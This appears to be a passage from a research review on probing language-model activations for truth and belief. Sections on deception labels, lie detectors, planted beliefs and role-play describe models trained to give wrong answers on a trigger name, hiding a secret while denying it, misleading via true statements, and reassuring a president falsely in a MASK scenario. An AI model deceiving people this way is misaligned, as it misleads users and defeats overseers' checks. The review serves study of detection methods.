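If probes tracked plausible wording, they should be less accurate on awkward sentences. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets by adding typos and stray punctuation, inverting the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, more than 2,000 across ten models, so a lower score could not come from a probe failing to transfer from the original wording. They used average perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model.

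On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, linear and nonlinear probes of Llama 3.1 8B both reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and the other datasets and most of the other models showed the same trend. The decline was about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge in a form that depends on superficial resemblance to their training data.

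The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper calls its slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with a single predictor. In the comparison between models, the slopes range from −0.07 for one Gemma model to −1.53 for the largest Llama model. Llama 3.1 8B has a reported slope of −1.76 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

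Translation lowered the scores sharply without raising perplexity, so plausible wording cannot be the whole explanation. Some transformations may also have removed the fact or changed the correct label. A model may not recognise a city with a misspelled name, and a machine translation keeps the original's label but may no longer make the same claim.

Negation barely affected the nonlinear probes when they were trained on negated statements. The activations therefore encode whether such statements are true, and the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found probably came from what their probes had learned.

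### How a truth direction can arise

Predicting text does not obviously require a model to distinguish true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the distinction helps because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one false statement can therefore assign a higher probability to further false ones.

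They built an artificial world to show how this could work. Each text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo", and $g(x)$ is the correct attribute for subject $x$. Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random. The main experiment used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$. The network had a single attention layer with one head, followed by normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed length.

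A network that has memorised $g$ but ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of attributes. That is about 0.99, even after "France, Rome", when the second attribute will be random. If there are many attributes, noticing whether the first pair is true improves the average prediction by

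$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, which is 1 bit when $\rho = 0.5$ but only 0.08 bits when $\rho = 0.99$.

Training had two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the network memorised the pairs and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even in false texts. A linear probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false first pair. This second phase came later when false texts were rarer, and it never came in a network trained without false texts.

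The researchers worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the network. Attention combines the contributions of the first subject and attribute into

$$\zeta(x,y) = \big(\alpha_2\, e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1\, e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1\, u_{g(x)} - \beta_2\, u_y\big).$$

Here $e$ stands for input vectors and $u$ for output vectors, $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to, and all four coefficients are positive. For "France, Paris", both input vectors are France and both output vectors are Paris, so the terms largely cancel. For "France, Rome", the input vectors are France and Italy and the output vectors are Paris and Rome, so nothing cancels. The sum is therefore shorter for a true pair. After a true pair, normalisation then enlarges the rest of the activation, including the prediction for the second subject, which makes the network more confident. Normalisation also makes true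 and false texts linearly separable, which they were not before.

In this world, a statement is "true" if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually accompanied it in training. If most training texts had paired Australia with Sydney, "Australia, Sydney" would cancel and a probe would classify it as true. A truth direction that arises this way therefore tracks something closer to what the model believes than to what is true.

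The evidence that false claims cluster in real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled 2.1 percent of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators labelled an event false when the article reported that it had not happened. An accurate article can contain many such events, so the result does not show that false assertions occur together.

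Ravfogel and colleagues found better support in Llama 3 8B. The model was about 4.5 times less likely to complete a factual statement correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations at layer 11 from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again. They consider their mechanism one of several possible ones and do not expect full-sized models to use exactly the same one.

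### Playing a character

A prompt can also introduce a speaker with false views. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), models played 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 that the character would have rejected, on matching topics. They trained probes on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements and rescaled their scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

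The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. Character training teaches the model a written account of a character's worldview, then trains it to describe itself in character. Emergent misalignment is a broad change in behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The probe score in that row is for false claims about history, mainly ones that deny or endorse atrocities. The last two columns show how often the model defended false claims when challenged and how often it later reasoned from them.

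| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended (%) | Claims used in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56 | 82 |

After training on answers written in character, the model identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, yet the probe scores barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true. That counts against the idea that the probe simply tracks the speaker's view. The persona still had some influence, since for all 15 characters the probe gave higher scores to false claims the character would accept than to those it would reject.

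The average score for claims the character would accept was 0.43 after this training, which implies it was about 0.38 before. Obsolete theories scored well above ordinary falsehoods even when the model was not playing a character. The model may be unsure about them, or the probe may partly track how often such claims appear in text. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could be measuring coherence or likelihood, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe and behavioural results.

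Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave eight published linear probes a harder test. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. If every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows an assistant prompt, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both true and false answers after the same persona prompt, and many of the probes failed.

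To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth conflicts with another property that a probe might detect instead. In the first, worked examples reward false answers, which makes the next false answer more likely than the true one. The second describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but is not allowed to say so. The third asks for an answer in square brackets, then gives the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

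The researchers then trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three tests. This suggests that better-chosen training examples can remove some of the confusion. However, the same team designed the probe and the tests, and a probe that passes these three might still fail a test against another rival.

The two role-play studies disagree less than they appear to. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much a persona changes the average score of false statements, whereas von Klinski and colleagues tested whether a probe can tell a true answer from a false one under the same persona. A probe can fail to tell them apart even if the persona barely changes the average score. The two studies also used probes with different training data, which von Klinski and colleagues consider the main reason for differences between the eight probes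 they tested.

### When the user replies

In the single-author preprint *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. On 80 questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered wrongly and was still wrong when the user asked again. The probe's score rose for 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one, and fell when it switched the other way.

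Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. But if the probe tracked correctness, its score would also rise and fall with the two kinds of switch. If repeating an answer also raises the score, that would account for the errors that persisted. On questions outside the probe's training data, the result held for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but did not hold for four other models.

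Tran compared several signals of what Qwen2.5-7B believed. As the conversation went on, the model's stated confidence fell, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose. When Tran asked it to choose between "true" and "false" for its own answer, the result barely changed unless the user argued for a wrong answer. Researchers who used different signals to decide what the model believed could label the same conversation differently.

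Asking the model again fixed almost none of its 81 errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving it the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the phrasing. The errors look like stable misconceptions until the user supplies an answer, but the model can copy that answer, so its agreement is weak evidence that its belief has changed.

### Labels for deception

To label a statement as deceptive, researchers must know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

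One difficulty is establishing intent. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened. To show that the model is trying to deceive Alice, researchers would have to vary the situation and check whether it adapts to what she already believes.

Role-play makes labelling even harder. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and expression as if writing a story. Every model that Smith and colleagues asked, except Gemma, rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The model may therefore be writing fiction at the user's request, without trying to mislead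 anyone.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept saying so when questioned, but it almost always dropped its MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. If the prompt changed what Gemini treats as true about itself, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, but a researcher who inferred Gemini's belief from an ordinary conversation would label it a lie.

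Beliefs and desires together explain actions, so an observer who knows two of the three can often work out the third. An observer can usually make a reasonable guess that an animal is acting from hunger or fear. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and in a plain conversation its only actions are further statements. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act through software tools, since an action can contradict a claim, but these actions also have many possible explanations.

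The model's written reasoning can sometimes supply a label. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the case is usually clear. But this method systematically mislabels as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down, so a probe that only detected talk of deception would score perfectly against these labels. Training a model to hold a chosen belief doesn't avoid the labeling problem, because researchers still have to verify that the model holds it.

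A narrower target is the known falsehood, a statement that contradicts what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think falsehoods would be easier to produce for study than strategic deception, but the labels would still depend on what the model believes, and role-play would still be ambiguous. A model can also deceive without stating a falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably do so with misleading statements. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and checking the answers for falsehoods, which might catch some of these cases.

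Von Klinski and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by defining the model's default belief as the answer that the default assistant gives consistently across five samples when it has no incentive to lie. They count any later statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, even in role-play, because the user receives the same false information either way. This definition makes labelling practical but leaves out intent, so an actor's lines would count as lies. The researchers also discard every question that the default assistant gets wrong. The default belief is therefore true for every remaining question, so these labels can separate truth from a persona's view but not from the model's own belief.

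## Can labels be carried over from artificial worlds, or dispensed with?

Researchers have tried several ways to work around the shortage of labels in real text. Some study records of human activity, such as chess games, from which a program can compute the state. Others choose the facts first and generate text that states them, or train a model to hold a belief they have chosen. Researchers have also developed a few methods meant to find what a model treats as true without using labels.

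### Chess games and computer programs

The moves and rules of chess determine the board, so a program can label every square after every move, even in games that people didn't play to supply data for experiments. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) uses such games to follow up a puzzling result from Othello, where the network trained on championship games represented the board less accurately than the one trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that the championship network had too few games to learn from, and trained two chess networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as the championship network had.

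Each network received games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. Linear probes then classified each square into one of 13 states: blank, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Following the "mine" and "yours" result from Othello, Karvonen fitted one set of probes to White's moves and another to Black's. The best probes were 99.6 percent accurate. Probes on networks with random weights reached about 75 percent, partly because at least half of a chessboard is always empty.

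To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen subtracted from the activations the probe's direction for a piece the network was about to move, on the square it occupied. After the edit, 92 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with about 41 percent without the edit. So a network trained on human games can represent the board and use it. This fits the explanation that the Othello network needed more games, although chess and Othello differ in other ways. A legal-move test also doesn't show whether the network treats two routes to the same position alike, which the championship network failed to do.

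The chess records contain another label that no rule can compute from the moves. Lichess lists each player's Elo rating, an estimate of skill based on past results. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent on a random network. Karvonen left out players in between because those with similar ratings are hard to tell apart, so the score applies only to clear cases. The network also seems to use this information. When games opened with 20 random moves, it won 16.7 percent of the time against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Adding the difference between the average activations for strong and weak players to the network's activations raised this to 43.2 percent.

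Program code is like chess in this respect. After the lines "x = 3" and "x = x + 2", an interpreter can record that x is 5, whether a person or a machine wrote the code. Jin and Rinard's robot experiment relied on the same principle. But if a program reads a file or takes a number from the user, its state also depends on that input, so the labeller needs the input as well as the code.

Even when the text determines the state, a network may not have had the evidence to learn it. Jin and Rinard call a hidden value *free* if two sets of rules explain the training data equally well but give it different values. If every division in the training programs came out even, the programs would fit both ordinary division and division that rounds down, so the value of 7 / 2 would be free. The interpreter would still supply a correct label, but a network that predicted the other value would be consistent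 with its training data.

Reliable labels therefore require a rule that a computer can execute and all the information the rule needs, but they don't require artificial data. Chess and code have such rules because people designed them that way, and Karvonen acknowledges that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

### Facts first, text second

Where no rule can extract the facts from a text, researchers can start with the facts, as TextWorld does, and then make the text more natural. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). They gave each of two people a random name, country, occupation and favourite food. A program put the six propositions into template sentences, such as "Carol lives in Italy." GPT-3.5 then rewrote each set of sentences as a short story and translated the story into Spanish. Feng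 and colleagues trained their probes only on the templates and tested them on all three versions. The labels for the stories came from the original list of facts.

Chalmers credits this method with easing the need for a new probe for every proposition. With 50 names and 50 countries, for example, there are 2,500 propositions of the form LivesIn(name, country), but only 100 words to recognise. The method recognises the words, identifies which belong together, and assembles them into propositions.

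A separate concept probe handles names, countries, occupations and foods. For each value $i$, such as Italy, the researchers take the average activation for that value and subtract the average over all values of the same kind. This gives a direction $u_i$. For an activation $Z$, the probe outputs

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases}\arg\max_i\; u_i \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i\; u_i \cdot Z > h,\\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

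where $h$ is a threshold. The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and the probes read layer 20 of its 40.

In "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", the concept probes find two names and two countries, but they would find the same four words if Greg and Laura swapped homes. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt suggested that each activation has one part for the word and another that marks the group it belongs to:

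$$Z_{\text{name}} = f_E(\text{name}) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{\text{country}} = f_A(\text{country}) + b_A(k).$$

Here $k$ is 0 for Greg and Italy and 1 for Laura and Peru. Feng and colleagues look for a matrix $H$ that makes $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ large only when $k = k'$.

To find it, they first erase the marks by moving both names' marks to their midpoint, and likewise for the countries. The model, asked where Greg lives, can then only guess between Italy and Peru. Next they shift the two names in opposite directions by a vector $x$ and the two countries by a vector $y$, and measure $F(x,y)$, the average probability of the right answers. $F$ starts at 0.5 and rises when $x$ and $y$ restore the link. The matrix is its mixed second derivative,

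$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x,y),$$

and its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the *binding subspace*.

To assemble its output, the method matches each country in the text with the name whose activation is most similar within the binding subspace. If Italy's activation is more similar to Greg's than to Laura's, the output is LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method doesn't have to identify the relation, because in this small world a country can appear only in LivesIn. Outside that world, "Greg has never lived in Italy" could produce the same output.

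The table compares the probes with asking the model about each fact. "All six" is the percentage of texts for which the output exactly matches the true list of propositions. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both lists divided by the number in either.

| Text | Probes, all six | Probes, overlap | Asking, all six | Asking, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.00 |
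| Stories | 55 | 0.90 | 93 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26 | 0.78 | 40 | 0.78 |

The right baseline for overlap is about 0.33, not zero. A method that finds every word but pairs them at random gets three of the six propositions right on average and adds three wrong ones, so three of the nine distinct propositions match, an overlap of 0.33. Feng and colleagues got almost exactly this score on templates and stories when they replaced the binding subspace with a random one.

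The concept probes seem to cause most of the errors on stories. They found the correct names in 99 percent of the English stories, the countries in 92 percent, the occupations in 88 percent and the foods in 85 percent. If these errors were independent, even perfect binding would yield all six correct propositions for only 68 percent of the English stories. The same calculation gives 35 percent for the Spanish stories. Some labels may also be wrong, since GPT-3.5 can drop or alter a fact while rewriting. This was probably uncommon in English, where the model's answers matched the whole list for 93 percent of stories.

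The probes did better than the model's answers when something interfered with the answers. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" in front of each template text. When asked, the model then gave the full list only 7 percent of the time, but the probes still recovered it 98 percent of the time. When the researchers trained the model to answer questions about the Spanish stories wrongly, its answers had no overlap with the facts, while the probes' overlap fell only from 0.78 to 0.68. In these cases the probes evidently decoded what the text stated rather than what the model was about to answer.

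With three people instead of two, the similarity measure no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. Papers also disagree about what the subspace encodes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) concludes that it mainly records the order in which items appear, and calls for tests on real data. Feng and colleagues found some information about order in their own subspace. They also showed that it gives the right pairs in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", but there too the first name goes with the first country. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that its own version of the subspace shifts position between contexts, though in a regular way. A subspace fitted to templates might therefore miss some of the binding information in other texts.

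The facts in these stories also never change. In the boxes task, Tang and colleagues found that models often computed a box's contents only when asked about them, and propositional probes cannot read a state that the model hasn't yet computed.

### Examples written by another model

Many properties have no list of facts to start from. A company that wants a probe to detect harmful replies, for instance, usually asks a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. The label for each reply is then the instruction the model received.

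*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many synthetic examples a probe needs. The probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, up to 590 per probe, and the tests used 14 sets of conversations from other sources. The table gives the median number of examples needed for half of the total improvement, first when training on a mixture of kinds of conversation and then when training only on the kind in the test. Transfer is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

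| Property | Examples needed, mixed | Examples needed, same kind | Transfer, model-written | Transfer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 22 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Follows the instruction | 164 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within one kind of conversation, the three properties are about equally easy to learn, but they differ in how well a probe trained on one kind works on another. An assistant can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without good reason, contradicting a document, or repeating an old answer after the user has supplied new information. Examples of one failure do little to help a probe detect the others, so the training set has to cover them all. Checkervarty attributes 79 percent of the gap between instruction-following and the other two properties to incomplete coverage, or 66 percent when the training examples are real.

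Adding more model-written examples does not close the gap to real conversations, however. Probes trained on them levelled off at an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, whereas probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached 0.99 to 1.00. The best remedy was to show a language model samples of the target conversations before it wrote the prompts, which raised the AUROC by up to 0.23. More examples can also make a probe worse. When the writing model received only a definition and one example pair, the AUROC of the instruction probe trained on Llama 3.3's conversations fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590. The probe may have learned more about Llama's writing style than about following instructions.

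The "real" conversations come from public datasets, but they are not wholly natural because some replies are template refusals. GPT-4o rated the stakes. For the other two properties, the study kept an example only if language-model judges agreed on its label, and people checked 30 to 40 percent of those examples. These labels are judgements rather than ground truth of the kind a chess position provides, so an AUROC near 1 shows that a probe can reproduce the judgements in clear cases.

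### Models with planted beliefs

Labels for the facts in a text do not show what a model believes, whatever the text's source. Researchers can get closer to labels for beliefs by training a model to hold, or at least express, beliefs they have chosen. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 12 + 34, he rejects 46 and accepts 56. A program can label every example with both the correct answer and Bob's.

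In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model will give, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either. In Bob's prompts, the two can differ. Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between two reference AUROCs a probe recovered, using the same calculation as for headroom. The lower AUROC comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in his prompts, and the higher from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best probe, trained on Alice's prompts, recovered 89 percent of the gap on Bob's. It usually still predicted the correct answer when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers.

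In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75 percent of the gap between reference AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, which puts its own AUROC at about 0.79. The test imitates a situation in which people can check only the easy answers. They could not use questions that human experts can't answer, because nobody would have had the correct answers to score the probes against.

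These models probably don't believe Bob's answers, since they were trained to respond to a name and the same model answers correctly for Alice. Probes trained on Bob's answers in his prompts also failed to track the model's output on Alice's prompts. So both answers seem to be readable from the activations, and which one a probe recovers depends on its training labels.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to compare ways of uncovering a model's knowledge. One of its models behaves as if the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Because the researchers planted the secret, they could check every guess. The most effective technique supplied the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, without examining activations.

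*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tried to plant something more like a belief by training copies of Qwen3-32B on articles, reports and forum threads from four invented worlds. Most people use chatbots to help others in one world, to exploit others in another, to pursue legitimate goals of their own in a third, and just to finish a task in the fourth. Each world had 12,358 training documents, written to outlines that matched across worlds so that the documents differed mainly in people's motives.

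The researchers then fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words together with their negations, and applied it unchanged to the new models. Each model's claims about its own world scored as more true than claims about the other three, and this held when the researchers negated the claims. The four worlds contradict each other about the main motive, so at most one can be right, and a direction that tracked truth alone would score the same world highest in every model. The fitted direction instead tracks what each model learned, even though its training labels came from ordinary facts.

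This suggests that planted beliefs and ordinary ones share at least part of their representation. Likelihood could also explain the result, because training on thousands of documents made the claims planted in each model more probable as text. The negation test rules out simple familiarity with the words, but not likelihood, because such training also makes a negated claim less probable. The method of planting seems to matter too. In the role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues, training on answers written in character barely changed the probe scores.

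The behavioural evidence is mixed. Kumar and colleagues found that models from the exploitative and helpful worlds still differed in their estimates of users' motives after a message told them that their training had included false information. But the models' forecasts and choices didn't always match in a game where money sent to a partner triples and the partner may return some. After ten fair exchanges, models from the exploitative world sent chatbot users $3.70 on average and those from the helpful world sent about $8.60, although both expected almost the same return from sending the full $10. The planted belief may be poorly connected to the rest of what the model represents, or ordinary beliefs in language models may be just as loosely connected to action. Running the same test on a belief from ordinary training would help to distinguish these explanations.

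### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022 to find what a model knows without labelling statements as true or false. The method uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) explains how the method works and argues that it does not achieve its aim.

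The method turns each question $q_i$ into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x_i^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x_i^-$). It normalises the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability $p$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big).$$

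The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy the first. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is the same whether the probe assigns the high probability to the true answers or to the false ones, so researchers still need a few labels to decide whether a high probability means true or false.

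To prove that other features satisfy the loss equally well, let $h(q_i)$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Set $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$. The first term becomes $[h - (1 - (1-h))]^2 = 0$. The second is also zero, because one of the two outputs is always 0. A probe that outputs only whether the number of letters is even therefore achieves the lowest possible loss.

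Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. They start with any probe and any other classification of the questions. On each question where the two disagree, they replace both of the probe's outputs $p$ with $1-p$. The new probe gives the other classification, and a symmetrised version of the loss stays the same.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them, so the researchers tested this experimentally. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

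A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt introduced Alice as an expert and gave her a random opinion of the review, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant topic. Probes on a model trained to follow instructions were less affected, and they predicted Alice's opinion as clearly only when she repeated it emphatically.

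Two simpler methods without labels also found the distractions. One looks for the direction of greatest variation, and the other looks for two clusters. The first had performed nearly as well as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments, so most of the original success may have come from comparing paired texts rather than from the consistency rule. Plots of the activations showed that the reviews' sentiment was still present but less prominent than the added word. Labels determine which of the readable features a probe uses, and the loss function can't do this in their place.

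Mallen and colleagues found the same pattern in a less contrived setting. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent of the gap when they trained it only on Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when they trained it on all examples from both characters. Getting the better result requires knowing which examples to trust, which is itself a kind of label. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Their experiments don't prove this, but a method would need some further property that separates the two.

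Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, but someone still needs labels to name the features. Chalmers notes that a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge can also respond to other bridges. To decide whether it means that bridge or bridges in general, someone has to know which bridge each text or picture is about. He values autoencoders because they can reveal features that nobody thought to look for, but considers them better suited to concepts than to propositions. He suggests combining them with binding probes, so that features for *Australia* and *hot* could be joined into "Australia is hot". Anyone checking the result would still need to know whether that proposition was true according to the text or in the world.

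### From artificial settings to natural use

A method that works perfectly in an artificial setting may still give misleading results in ordinary use. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that probes cannot establish what a model believes unless researchers also observe its behaviour in many different situations.

Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a purpose. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. If researchers use a probe only on isolated statements, belief and acceptance could produce the same activations and the same score. They compare the problem to research on weakly electric fish. Scientists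 who applied electrical signals to the whole fish learned how it avoids interference from other fish, but they discovered a separate mechanism for detecting prey only after watching it hunt.

The argument raises a serious problem for artificial worlds. Othello-GPT only predicts the next move, so no experiment on it can separate belief from acceptance. A modest change of style and language can also reduce accuracy sharply, as the propositional probes' fall from 97 to 55 to 26 percent shows. The Othello probes are less apt as the early support for a "truth direction" that the paper takes them to be, because they read the contents of squares, not whether statements were true.

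A good reply is that watching behaviour has the same weakness. Someone who saw only the Spanish answers of the model that Feng and colleagues trained to err would conclude that it had misunderstood the stories. Asking in English, as Friedman and Duede would recommend, might correct that impression, but only if the observer thought of changing the language. The probes recovered most of the facts without a change of language. Artificial settings can also rule out methods, even if they cannot guarantee that the remaining ones will work elsewhere. Contrast-consistent search, for example, mistook "Banana" for an answer, so it would be hard to trust on a model's political claims.

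Friedman and Duede accept that research on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing, and claim only that it is not the largest part of the explanation. A researcher could test their distinction with a probe by keeping a proposition fixed, varying the evidence for it and the stakes of being wrong, and seeing which of the two changes the probe's score. They call designing a dataset for this a research task in itself. But the researcher would know the evidence and the stakes from writing them into each prompt, without establishing whether the proposition is true.
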